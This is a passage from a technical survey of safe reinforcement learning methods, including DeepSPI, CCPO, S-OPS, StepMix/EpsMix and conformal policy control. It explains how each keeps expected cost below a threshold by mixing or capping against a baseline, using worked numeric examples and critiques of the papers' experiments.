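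For finite sets of states and actions and exact advantages, Delgrange and colleagues proved that repeatedly choosing the best policy within this range never reduces total reward and eventually reaches the optimum. A second result also holds when the learner plans in a learned model of the environment, provided the largest ratio stays below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value in one update.

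Even with such small changes, the second result requires a very accurate model. Suppose the largest ratio is 1.005, episodes last 100 steps on average, and the model predicts every transition perfectly but has an average reward error of 0.001 per step. Under the theorem, the true improvement could still fall short of the predicted improvement by about 30. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy could earn more than 100 in total.

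The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, does not strictly enforce the range. It adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage, so that the policy and the model improve together.

A small maze shows why this helps. Two cells are equally good under a policy that always turns right, so PPO learned to treat them as the same. Turning up earns a large reward in one cell and a large penalty in the other. PPO therefore kept turning right in both and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and earned about 8.

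Delgrange and colleagues then tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, with random delays added to the controls. It scored higher overall and predicted the games' transitions more accurately than both PPO and a version of PPO that learned a model without restricting its effect on the policy. These results are strong for a method designed around cautious updates, but they provide little support for the second theorem. The comparison used a standard PPO implementation's default settings, and PPO commonly lets ratios change by 10% or 20% per update, far more than the 1% that the theorem would allow at a discount of 0.99.

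DeepSPI's guarantees apply only to reward. An operator with a separate safety cost would have to add a constraint, and the theorems do not cover that case.

### Choosing a direction that improves both reward and risk

A small step can still increase risk if it goes in the wrong direction. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore also adjusts the direction of each update. Its algorithm, CCPO, learns a risk score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the policy is likely to break a constraint sooner or more severely. It then calculates the direction of policy change that increases reward fastest and the one that reduces risk fastest.

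If the two directions conflict, CCPO removes from each the part that works against the other and adds what remains. For a policy with two parameters, suppose the direction that increases reward is (10, 0) and the direction that reduces risk is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding them gives (9.4, 0.8), which increases risk because the reward direction is much longer. Removing the opposing parts first leaves (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8). CCPO then weights these to have equal influence, which gives about (0.58, 1.16). A short step in this direction increases reward and reduces risk.

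Hao and colleagues proved that this works whenever the two directions conflict without being exact opposites, if the step is small enough. They also proved that the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of its lowest possible value after a finite number of updates, and stays there. The learner then reaches a policy that no small change could improve much without raising risk.

The assumptions are demanding. The learner must know both directions exactly, the current state and action must fully determine the next state, and reward and risk must change smoothly with the policy's parameters. The finite-step theorem also assumes that whenever a policy's risk is well above its minimum, some small change would reduce it. An operator cannot check this last assumption for neural networks.

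The finite number of updates in the theorem can be very large. With every constant of the problem set to 1, a tolerance of 0.01 for risk and a tolerance of 0.1 for reward, the formula allows about 2.6 trillion updates before the risk becomes low. Hao and colleagues used 1,600 updates in one of their experiments, so in practice the method learns far faster than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also does not show that the policies are safe during those updates, because it compares risk with its lowest possible value rather than with a threshold.

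That experiment was an emergency braking task with 15 starting positions. CCPO stopped in time from all of them, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the best possible. CPO did too, but its cost was 39% above the best possible. CUP failed from at least one position. Hao and colleagues then compared the algorithms on four simulated navigation tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the percentage of constraint violations near the end of training, with the reward in brackets.

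| Algorithm | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% (22.4) | 46.9% (12.7) | 4.8% (25.7) | 26.1% (17.7) |
| CUP | 41.1% (21.0) | 16.5% (−1.4) | 2.1% (17.5) | 15.2% (4.0) |
| CCPO | 4.9% (23.7) | 0.5% (28.6) | 0.3% (25.1) | 4.5% (13.9) |

CCPO had far fewer violations, usually without giving up much reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO and CUP, which limit the average cost and may satisfy that limit even if many episodes exceed it. The figures also cover only the last 10% of training. In the point robot and car tasks, CCPO's violation rate started higher and fell during early training, so a real system would still need a safe baseline in that period.

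### How small steps add up

The methods above measure each step from the current policy, which changes with every update, so many small steps in the same direction can take the policy far from the baseline.

The operator's existing policy from the earlier example, which plays action B in 5% of rounds, is the baseline here. An algorithm that maximizes only reward raises B's share as far as each update allows. The expected cost passes the threshold of 0.10 once that share exceeds 28.6%.

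| Limit on each update | Update at which expected cost exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 0.01 | 5th |
| Ratio of at most 1.10 | 19th |
| Ratio of at most 1.01 | 176th |

Under the divergence limit, B's share reaches about 50% after eight updates. The policy's KL divergence from the original baseline is then about 0.8, or 80 times the per-update limit. Conservative policy iteration also drifts. With a fraction of 0.1, the original policy's weight in the mixture falls below 10% after 22 updates.

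CPO checks the cost constraint again at every update, so it would stop raising B's share when the estimated cost reached the threshold, and the violations its bound allows do not add up from one update to the next. But this protection depends on the cost estimate. If the estimate is too low, the policy can still drift into unsafe behaviour.

Some drift is necessary, since a learner must leave the baseline to improve on it. Drift matters less when the learner collects new data after every update, because its estimates then describe the states it currently visits. A learner restricted to the baseline's old records cannot refresh its estimates, so once earlier updates have moved the policy far from the baseline, even a tiny update may rely on estimates for states the baseline never visited.

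An operator can prevent this by measuring distance from the baseline instead of from the current policy. SPACE does so, although it increases the allowed distance when progress stalls. A ratio cap β also limits change relative to the fixed baseline, so repeated updates cannot add up to more change than the cap allows.

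## Computing the mixture of candidate and baseline

Capping how far the policy moves from the baseline limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but a candidate within the cap may still have a pessimistic cost above the threshold. The learner can use such a candidate by mixing it with the baseline.

### The mixing rule

At the start of each episode, the learner picks the baseline with probability λ or the candidate with probability 1 − λ, and follows the chosen policy to the end. The baseline's expected cost is at most c₀, and the candidate's is very probably at most w. The learner therefore needs

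λc₀ + (1 − λ)w ≤ τ.

Collecting the terms in λ gives λ(w − c₀) ≥ w − τ. If w is at most τ, the candidate is already in the estimated safe set and λ can be zero. Otherwise the smallest safe baseline weight is

λ = (w − τ)/(w − c₀).

The table applies the rule with τ = 0.10. Action B has a true cost of 0.25, so w = 0.25 corresponds to a learner with an exact estimate of this cost, and w = 0.40 corresponds to a learner whose estimate is still uncertain.

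| Baseline cost c₀ | Pessimistic cost w | Baseline weight λ | How often the candidate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3 episodes in 4 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2 in 7 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1 in 16 |

The last two rows both limit the learner to running the candidate once in 16 episodes. This limit applies to a completely unknown candidate when the margin is 0.06, and to action B when the margin is 0.01, even if the learner knows B's cost exactly. The denominator w − c₀ equals the excess w − τ plus the margin d, so MA-OPS runs (w − τ)/d baseline episodes for each exploratory one.

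When the learner is unsure of the candidate's cost, the mixture usually costs less than the threshold. With w = 0.40 and a true cost of 0.25, the expected cost of an episode is 0.83 × 0.04 + 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.075. This is 0.025 below the threshold because the learner does not know B's true cost.

If several costs each have their own threshold, the learner applies the rule to each cost and uses the largest λ. The cost that determines λ need not be the one with the largest excess. Suppose action B also uses energy, with a threshold of 0.30, a baseline cost of 0.29 and a pessimistic cost of 0.35. The excess is 0.05, a third of the excess in safety cost, but the margin is only 0.01. The energy limit therefore requires λ = 0.83, while the safety limit requires 0.71, so the learner uses 0.83.

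### S-OPS: optimistic search, pessimistic mixing

Stradi and colleagues built this rule into an algorithm called S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search). Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. S-OPS works as follows:

1. Start with a candidate that picks actions at random, and assume the worst possible cost, w = H. The first baseline weight is then λ₀ = (H − τ)/(H − c₀).
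2. Choose between the baseline and the candidate once, at the start of the episode, and follow the chosen policy throughout.
3. Use the observed costs and transitions to narrow the confidence bounds.
4. Shift the candidate away from actions that earned little reward.
5. Move the result to the nearest policy that would satisfy the cost limit under the most favourable costs and transition probabilities the data allow. This policy is the next candidate.
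6. Bound the candidate's cost under the least favourable values to get w, and set λ by the mixing rule. If step 5 has no solution, set λ = 1 and run the baseline.

The learner sees rewards only along its own path, so in Step 4 S-OPS divides each observed loss of reward by the highest plausible probability of visiting that state and taking that action, plus a small constant. A loss observed in a rarely visited state therefore counts for more.

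The optimistic test in step 5 keeps the best safe policy within the search, because with high probability that policy's most favourable cost is never above τ. How often the learner may run the policy that the search finds depends on the pessimistic test in step 6. If the confidence bounds hold, the expected cost of every episode is at most λc₀ + (1 − λ)w, which the rule keeps at or below τ. Stradi and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within this limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ is the error allowed for each group of bounds.

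The three-action example shows how the two tests work together. Suppose the bounds on each action's cost lie u above and below its true value, and the candidate is the highest-reward policy that passes the optimistic test. This choice of candidate is a simplification, since S-OPS moves towards such a policy gradually.

| Allowance u | Candidate's share of B | w | λ | True cost of candidate | True cost of mixture |
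|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.06 | 47% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 0.03 | 29% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 18% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.093 |
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.102 | 0.03 | 0.101 | 0.099 |

In every row, the candidate is unsafe because the optimistic test allows slightly too much of B, but the mixture is safe. As the bounds tighten, the candidate approaches the best policy, which plays B 11.8% of the time and A otherwise, and the baseline's weight in the mixture falls almost to zero.

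The baseline weight must fall in this way because the candidate's optimistic cost is at most τ, so its pessimistic cost can exceed τ by no more than the width of its confidence interval, which is 2u here. Zuo and Stradi use this relation to bound how much S-OPS relies on the baseline. It also explains why the search needs the optimistic test, since a learner that chose by reward alone would pick B every time, and λ would settle at 0.71 however much data it collected.

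### Why the candidate runs before it is certified

A learner may have to run a policy whose pessimistic cost is four times the threshold, despite the apparent risk, because the baseline may never visit the states or take the actions that would bring w down to τ.

Mixing avoids this because the baseline's margin offsets the risk of exploring. Since w cannot exceed H, λ never exceeds λ₀, which is below 1. Whenever the optimistic search finds a candidate, the learner therefore runs it with probability at least d/(H − c₀), which is one episode in 16 in the single-step example.

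In an episode where the learner has chosen the candidate, the expected cost may be well above τ. An operator who objects to this needs a different way of mixing the two policies.

### One choice per episode or one per step

The derivation of λ assumes that the learner follows one policy, either the baseline or the candidate, for a whole episode. The expected cost of an episode is then the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs, whatever the transition probabilities are. This no longer holds if the learner chooses between the policies afresh at every step.

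A car is in the middle of a road, with a barrier two steps ahead, and moves one position to the left or right at each step. A policy that always moves left and one that always moves right both avoid the barrier. Each has an expected cost of zero, so the mixing rule would allow any combination of them. But if the car chooses between them independently at each step, it may move once in each direction, return to the middle and hit the barrier. With equal probabilities, this happens in half of all episodes. Moving left with probability 0.83 at each step still gives a collision rate of 28%.

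Mixing at every step can also give a lower cost than the average. The delivery robot in the previous section had a cost of 0.098 when it followed the new policy in 40% of its decisions. If it had followed the new policy for 40% of its trips, the cost would have been about 0.184, because on each of those trips it would have both entered the alley and driven fast. The learner cannot determine whether the cost of the step-by-step mixture is above or below the average without bounding that cost directly.

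An episode mixture can be converted into an ordinary policy that chooses an action at each step and has the same expected cost. In each state, the converted policy weights the two components by how likely each was to have brought the learner there. Once the car is on the left, only the keep-left policy could have put it there, so the converted policy continues left. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to combine every policy from a run into a single safe one. The paper's formula contains the true transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate. Picking one of the past policies at random for each episode has the same expected cost and does not require these probabilities.

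### StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues found a way to mix within an episode that keeps the weighted average exact. With their minimum on expected reward rewritten as a limit on cost, their algorithm, StepMix, works as follows in each episode:

1. Find an optimistic policy, meaning the one with the best total reward that the data allow.
2. Build a series of policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and then hand over to the optimistic policy. With h = H the baseline runs throughout, and with h = 0 the optimistic policy does.
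3. Compute the pessimistic cost w_h of each policy in the series.
4. Find the earliest handover for which w_h is at most τ. If this is h = 0, run the optimistic policy. If no handover passes, run the baseline.
5. Otherwise, mix this policy with the one that hands over a step earlier. The earlier handover gets a share of (τ − w_h)/(w_{h−1} − w_h).

The two policies in step 5 behave identically before step h, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. They also behave identically afterwards, so they have the same future from any given state. Because they differ only at step h, the learner can choose randomly between them either then or at the start of the episode, with the same result. The car could not alternate between left and right, because the mixture chooses between the two policies' actions at only one step.

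A handover between two safe policies can be dangerous, as when a car keeps left for one step and then keeps right. StepMix therefore bounds the cost of each handover separately and doesn't assume that the cost falls steadily as h grows.

Li and colleagues' second algorithm, EpsMix, mixes whole episodes as S-OPS does. Suppose an episode has three steps and the pessimistic costs are 0.04 for the baseline, 0.07 for a handover after two steps, 0.15 for a handover after one step, and 0.40 for the optimistic policy throughout. With τ = 0.10, the two algorithms would act as follows:

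| | StepMix | EpsMix |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Baseline | Optimistic policy in 1 episode in 6, baseline in the rest |
| Step 2 | Optimistic policy with probability 37.5%, otherwise baseline | Same policy as in step 1 |
| Step 3 | Optimistic policy | Same policy as in step 1 |
| Highest pessimistic cost of any policy it may select | 0.10 | 0.40 |

StepMix uses part of the new policy in every episode, and the policy it runs in each episode meets the limit on its own. When the pessimistic cost is four times the threshold, EpsMix runs the whole new policy in one episode in six. Li and colleagues therefore call EpsMix less conservative, although both have the same guarantee before EpsMix draws which policy to run. StepMix suits an operator who wants every episode's policy to meet the limit. It does not guarantee that every action is safe, because it may still choose a risky one at step h.

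Neither algorithm should be used unchanged with a separate safety cost. When the constraint is a minimum reward, the policy with the best reward always satisfies it, so with enough data the optimistic policy passes the test. With a separate cost, the optimistic policy in the three-action example is always to play B. EpsMix would then permanently mix B with the baseline, which earns 0.614 a round, and would never switch to mixing B with A, which earns 0.635. An operator with a separate cost needs the optimistic cost test from step 5 of S-OPS.

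### Experiments with StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues first tested the two algorithms in the same kind of small random environment they used for learned baselines. The baseline chose actions at random but favoured the better ones. Over ten runs at each setting, both algorithms stayed with the baseline at first, then converged to the best policy without violating the constraint. EpsMix was slightly faster, probably because it tries the whole new policy from the start. An algorithm that ignored the constraint also found the best policy but violated the constraint in early episodes. A stricter constraint delayed both mixing algorithms, and a better baseline improved their results throughout.

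The second experiment compared them with two algorithms for general safety costs, which choose a policy from an estimated safe set instead of mixing. These were OptPess-LP, from Liu and colleagues, and DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that adds optimism about transitions to pessimism about costs. The environment had four states, two actions and three steps. To make the problems match, Li and colleagues defined cost as 1 minus reward. The results are averages over ten runs.

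| Algorithm | Behaviour | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| StepMix and EpsMix | Left the baseline after DOPE | Least |
| DOPE | Left the baseline first | Much more than StepMix and EpsMix |
| OptPess-LP | Never left the baseline | Grew in proportion to the number of episodes |

None of the four algorithms violated the constraint. OptPess-LP's result shows that a learner can have a perfect safety record simply because it has learned nothing. DOPE's result shows that leaving the baseline early helps little if the later exploration is inefficient.

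The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of mixing than it appears. StepMix and EpsMix also use tighter confidence bounds, which account for how much outcomes vary, and Li and colleagues did not test these bounds without mixing. They also designed both algorithms for the case where cost is the opposite of reward, whereas DOPE and OptPess-LP have to allow for costs that conflict with it. The test environment, with eight state-action pairs, is also far smaller than any practical problem.

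### Averaging the actions

If actions are quantities such as doses or motor speeds, the learner can average the actions themselves instead of choosing between policies. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, do this for single-step decisions, following an idea from Khezeli and Bitar. The learner plays

(1 − ρ₁) × baseline action + ρ₁ × random exploration vector,

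where ρ₁ is a small number. (It is unrelated to the margin ρ.) They assume that expected reward is linear in the action's features, as OPLB does for cost, so the reward of the averaged action is exactly the average of the two rewards. The set of actions must also be convex, meaning that every point between two available actions is available too.

Here, the expected reward must meet a minimum in every round. Suppose the baseline earns 0.50, the minimum is 0.45, and the worst exploration vector could earn −1. Then ρ₁, the weight on the exploration vector, must satisfy 0.50(1 − ρ₁) − ρ₁ ≥ 0.45, so it can be at most about 3.3%. This is the same mixing rule as before, with reward in place of cost.

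The learner plays the averaged action when no action is certain to meet the minimum or when it has too little data in some direction of the feature space. Otherwise, it plays the action that looks best in the estimated safe set. Moradipari and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with an averaged action grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

With averaging, unlike with either kind of random choice, every action the learner plays meets the limit, so the method works even when the constraint applies to each action. However, learning is slower, as with the weaker versions of the notification change.

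Averaging the candidate and baseline actions makes sense only if the intermediate action is also safe. If one policy steers left around a barrier and the other steers right, the averaged action drives straight into it. When cost rises at an increasing rate as the action gets stronger, as it often does with speed, the cost of the averaged action is lower than the average of the two costs, and the mixing rule remains safe. If the cost is highest between the two actions, the rule can fail badly. In a process with several steps, averaging also changes which states the learner reaches, so even linear costs at each step do not make the total cost a weighted average of the two policies' total costs.

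### A schedule with fixed stages

S-OPS recomputes λ after every episode. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, instead lower it in stages by a formula fixed in advance. Their learner first trains in a simulator on many versions of a task. It produces a list of candidates, each with a predicted reward and safety margin, and one baseline that is safe in every version. It then faces an unknown real version of the task:

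1. Select the candidate with the highest predicted reward and set λ = 1, so that only the baseline runs.
2. Run the current mixture and compare its average reward and cost with the predictions.
3. If either differs by more than sampling error and simulator error can explain, discard the candidate and return to step 1 with the next one.
4. If the predictions hold for long enough, lower λ and return to step 2.
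5. Stop lowering λ once the baseline's share is about as small as the simulator error.

Let γ be the discount and d the baseline's predicted margin, with a cost or credit of at most 1 at each step. By the end of the first stage, the data have confirmed that the baseline's true margin is at least about d/2. Nothing is yet known about the candidate, which could exceed the limit by as much as 1/(1 − γ). Applying the mixing rule to these two values gives a ratio of baseline to candidate episodes of

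λ/(1 − λ) = 2/((1 − γ)d).

Each later update multiplies this ratio by about two thirds. The update is safe because the expected cost of an episode mixture is linear in λ. If the current mixture has a confirmed margin below the limit, a mixture with slightly more weight on the candidate must also stay within the limit, even in the worst case allowed by the remaining uncertainty. The proof repeats this argument at each stage, starting from the baseline.

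The exponentially fast approach to the candidate that Ni and Kamgarpour describe is measured in updates, and the stages can become very long. The number of episodes in a stage is inversely proportional to the square of the mixture's predicted margin. The best candidates usually lie at the limit, with no margin of their own, so the mixture's margin shrinks with λ. The table applies the formula to such a candidate, with γ = 0.9, d = 1, a run of 100 million episodes, a failure probability of 5% and a perfect simulator.

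| Updates so far | Baseline weight λ | Episodes before the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73,000 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 115,000 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 620,000 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 18 million |

Once λ is small, each update reduces it by a third and makes the next stage 2.25 times as long, so λ falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. A candidate with a predicted margin of 0.5 would avoid this slowdown, because no stage would exceed about 290,000 episodes. An operator could sensibly give up a little reward for a candidate slightly inside the limit.

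The simulator must also be extremely accurate. The theorem requires (8L + 18)ε ≤ d, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest difference in reward, cost or transition probabilities between the real task and the closest simulated one. For γ = 0.9 and d = 1, ε must be at most about 0.00065, which few simulators of physical systems could achieve.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where the learner had to reach a goal while limiting its time in dangerous squares. The versions of the task differed only in how often a move went in a random direction. When random moves were rare, the best route was a short path between the dangerous areas, and when they were more common, it was a longer path around the edge. The baseline was the best policy for the highest rate of random moves. On ten test tasks, the new method and three existing methods all satisfied the constraint,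 and the new method lost about half as much reward as the best of the others. This supports the idea of preparing candidates in advance, but the test was close to the ideal case for it because only the rate of random moves was unknown.

### A schedule that follows the data

Li, Shu and colleagues apply the S-OPS rule to learners with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. Their algorithm, CSTRL (Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning), needs the best safe value of each objective, so it runs one search for the overall policy and another for each objective. Each search has its own candidate and baseline weight, and the learner runs an episode for each search in every round.

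CSTRL starts from the same λ₀ as S-OPS, recomputes λ after every episode and uses the baseline if the optimistic search finds no candidate. It relies on the baseline slightly less because it bounds cost more tightly. Suppose a candidate leads to one of two states with pessimistic costs of 0.3 and 0.1, and each state has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. S-OPS takes the highest probability for each state separately, which gives w = 0.28 and λ = 0.75. CSTRL requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives w = 0.24 and λ = 0.70.

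The same rule can also limit the expected cost at individual steps. CSTRL treats each restricted step as a separate constraint and uses the largest λ. It still chooses one policy for the whole episode, so the expected cost at each step is also a weighted average of the two policies' expected costs.

Li, Shu and colleagues proved that the sum of the baseline weights over T episodes grows at most in proportion to √T. The average weight therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so the bound on the average is a tenth as large for a run 100 times as long. Individual weights can still rise, because an update may move the candidate towards actions with little data, which raises the baseline weight w until the learner has tried those actions.

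The bound also contains a large factor, H⁴S^{3/2}√A/d², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With three steps, five states, five actions and a margin of 0.3, this factor is about 22,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the average weight then drops below 1 only after about 500 million episodes. The actual weight probably falls much sooner, but Li, Shu and colleagues report no experiments to show how much sooner.

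## Setting the limit from the baseline's own records

The mixing rule needs the candidate's pessimistic cost, which the methods so far obtain by counting visits to states and actions or by fitting a model of cost. Neither works well for a language model, which can write so many different texts that it rarely writes the same one twice. But an operator who runs both the baseline and the candidate can compute the probability each assigns to any text. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities and the baseline's records to work out how far a candidate may safely move from the baseline.

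Conformal policy control (CPC) treats each round as a single step. The policy receives an input, such as a question, and produces a whole output, which counts as one action.

### Capping the probability ratio

CPC compares how likely an output is under the candidate and under the baseline. It gives each output a probability proportional to

min(candidate probability, β × baseline probability),

where β is the ratio cap. It then renormalises, meaning that it rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

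Suppose the baseline policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, while the candidate policy takes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Action 1 is harmless, and action 2 causes harm half the time. The ratio of the candidate's probability to the baseline's is 1/3 for action 1 and 7 for action 2.

| Ratio cap β | Before renormalising | Capped policy | Expected cost |
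|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 and 0.033 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.35 |

At a cap of 1/3, both actions are at the cap, so renormalising recovers the baseline policy. At a cap of 7, neither action is restricted, so the policy is the candidate. With a threshold of τ = 0.10, the highest safe cap is 0.75, which gives action 2 a probability of 20%.

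The cap applies before renormalising, so the final ratio can exceed the cap. For example, with a cap of 2, the policy plays action 2 with probability 0.40, four times as often as the baseline.

With two actions, capping produces the same policies as mixing the candidate with the baseline. With more actions, capping most strongly reduces the probability of actions the baseline rarely takes. Suppose the baseline takes an action with probability 0.01% and the candidate takes it with probability 30%. A mixture with a baseline weight of 0.83 would take it in about 5% of rounds, whereas a cap of 2 limits it to 0.02% before renormalising. This is useful because the baseline's records contain almost no evidence about such an action.

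### Estimating the cost of a policy that has never run

The records come from the baseline, but the learner needs the cost of the capped policy. Importance weighting estimates that cost by giving each record a weight equal to its output's probability under the capped policy divided by the same output's probability under the baseline.

In the example, suppose the baseline has 1,000 records, 900 of action 1 and 100 of action 2, and 50 of the action 2 records are harmful. With a cap of 1, each record of action 1 has a weight of 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 and each record of action 2 has a weight of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The 50 harmful records then count as 125, so the estimated cost is 125/1,000 = 0.125, which is correct, and the learner can compute it without modeling which outputs are harmful or why.

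CPC makes this estimate more conservative by adding an imaginary record for the next output, with the highest possible cost and the largest weight any output could have. In the example, this raises the estimate to 127.5/1,002.5, or about 0.127.

The next table gives the highest cap that passes at τ = 0.10, assuming the records contain each action and each harm in exactly the expected proportions.

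| Baseline records | Harmful records | Highest cap | Probability of action 2 | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.35 | 10.5% | 0.053 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.61 | 16.9% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.73 | 19.6% | 0.098 |
| No limit | – | 0.75 | 20% | 0.100 |

The baseline margin still matters, even though CPC does not take c₀ as an input. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the baseline itself passes the test only with at least (1 − τ)/d records, and with fewer the learner stays with the baseline. This minimum is 18 records for the margin of 0.05 in this example and 90 for a margin of 0.01.

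With 20 records and one harm, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.32 on the baseline's cost at 95% confidence, so the earlier methods could not certify even the baseline from these records. CPC needs less data because its estimate is not an upper confidence bound and its guarantee holds only on average.

Bold candidates still need more records than cautious ones. At a cap of 7, the 100 records of action 2 carry 70% of the total weight, and the 1,000 records are about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large probability ratios may require larger samples. Ratios grow quickly with text length. If the candidate makes each of 200 words 5% more likely than the baseline does, the ratio for the whole text is about 17,000.

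### Why the search runs from cautious to bold

If we estimate the cost of every candidate policy and pick the least conservative one whose estimate is within the limit, the chosen policy's estimated cost will tend to be too low. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, because a candidate whose cost is underestimated is more likely to pass.

Suppose 20 bold candidates each have a true cost of 0.12, above the threshold of 0.10, and the learner estimates each from 200 direct trials. Each has about a 23% chance of an estimate at or below 0.10. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Prinster and colleagues relate this to the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis for the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

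CPC therefore starts with the smallest cap and raises it in steps until the conservative estimate exceeds τ, then uses the previous cap. Stopping at the first failure prevents it from choosing a larger cap whose estimate is low only by chance.

The search order matters because expected cost does not always rise with the cap. Suppose the baseline plays three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the candidate plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and only action 2 can cause harm, which it does 40% of the time. The expected cost is 0.04 under the baseline, rises to 0.16 at a cap of 2, and falls to 0.08 under the unrestricted candidate. With τ = 0.10, the search stops at a cap of about 0.5 and never reaches the candidate, which is safe and may earn more. Stopping there avoids relying on an isolated good estimate.

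CPC builds on conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past records to choose a setting, such as the strictness of a filter, so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a limit. The original method assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that this assumption makes the choice of setting stable, and that stability keeps the expected loss under control. Without the assumption, the method needs another source of stability.

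### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected cost of the next output is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε,

where B is the highest possible cost. The stability term, ε, is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record replaces another. If B = 1, τ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the guaranteed limit is 0.118 instead of 0.10.

More records make the cap more stable. In the two-action example with 100 records, replacing a record of action 1 with a harmful record of action 2 lowers the cap from 0.61 to 0.51, a relative change of about 20%. With 1,000 records, the same replacement changes it by about 2%. Most replacements have a smaller effect, so ε is lower than these figures.

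The stability term can still be necessary when the search goes from cautious to bold. Prinster and colleagues show this with a small example for the simpler problem of choosing a setting that affects costs directly. The version below uses τ = 0.10 and a maximum cost of 0.15.

| Setting | Cost in case X | Cost in case Y | Cost in case Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
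| Bold | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner sees two of the three cases and chooses a setting for the hidden one, assuming a loss of 0.15 there. If X is hidden, every setting passes and the learner picks the boldest. If Y is hidden, the search stops at the bold setting, and if Z is hidden, it stops at the cautious one. Each of these choices has a loss of 0.15 on the hidden case. Every fixed setting has an average loss of at most 0.10, but the learner does worse because replacing one case changes its choice completely.

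To rule out such jumps, the theorem for directly adjustable costs also requires the cost to change smoothly with the setting, which an operator may be unable to check. CPC adjusts the policy instead, and the policy's form guarantees the smoothness CPC needs. For example, raising the cap by 10% cannot change any output's probability by a factor of more than 1.1. The operator therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how harm varies between outputs.

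The remaining assumptions are that the baseline's expected cost is at most τ, that costs are bounded, that the baseline passes its own test so the search can start, and that the two policies have the same set of possible outputs. An operator can enforce the last assumption by mixing a tiny share of the baseline into the candidate.

If the stability term is too large, the operator can aim for a lower threshold. For directly adjustable costs, Prinster and colleagues derive a lower threshold that restores the limit of τ when the operator knows how quickly costs can change with the setting. They state that a similar correction would work for CPC.

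### Producing the output

For a language model, the capped policy is hard to sample from directly, because renormalising would require adding up probabilities over every possible text. Rejection sampling avoids the sum:

1. Draw a draft from the baseline.
2. Divide its probability under the candidate by its probability under the baseline.
3. Accept the draft with a probability equal to this ratio divided by β, or 1 if the ratio is above β.
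4. If the draft fails, discard it and draw another.

In the two-action example with a cap of 0.75, the learner accepts every draft of action 2 and 44% of the drafts of action 1. Action 2 then makes up 0.10 of the 0.50 accepted, or 20%, as required. Because the learner accepts half of all drafts, it needs two drafts per output on average.

The learner can also draw from the candidate and accept each draft with probability β divided by the ratio, up to a maximum of 1. Here this method takes about 2.7 drafts per output. Drawing from the baseline is usually more efficient when the cap is small, and drawing from the candidate when it is large. Both methods achieve safety through extra computation instead of retraining, and the operator can change τ later by recalibrating with the same two policies.

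The held-out test of Sawarni and colleagues accepts or rejects a finished policy, whereas CPC can deploy a restrained version of a candidate that would be unsafe on its own. CPC also uses τ to calculate a cap on divergence, while other methods choose their divergence limits by trial and error during training.

### Experiments with policy control

Prinster and colleagues first applied CPC to active learning, in which a program chooses the data it learns from. They used three datasets: 8,192 records of a robot arm's movements, 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and 33,005 records from a survey of medical spending. The program started with 48 records from a safe region and then chose ten more, favouring those whose values it could predict least well.

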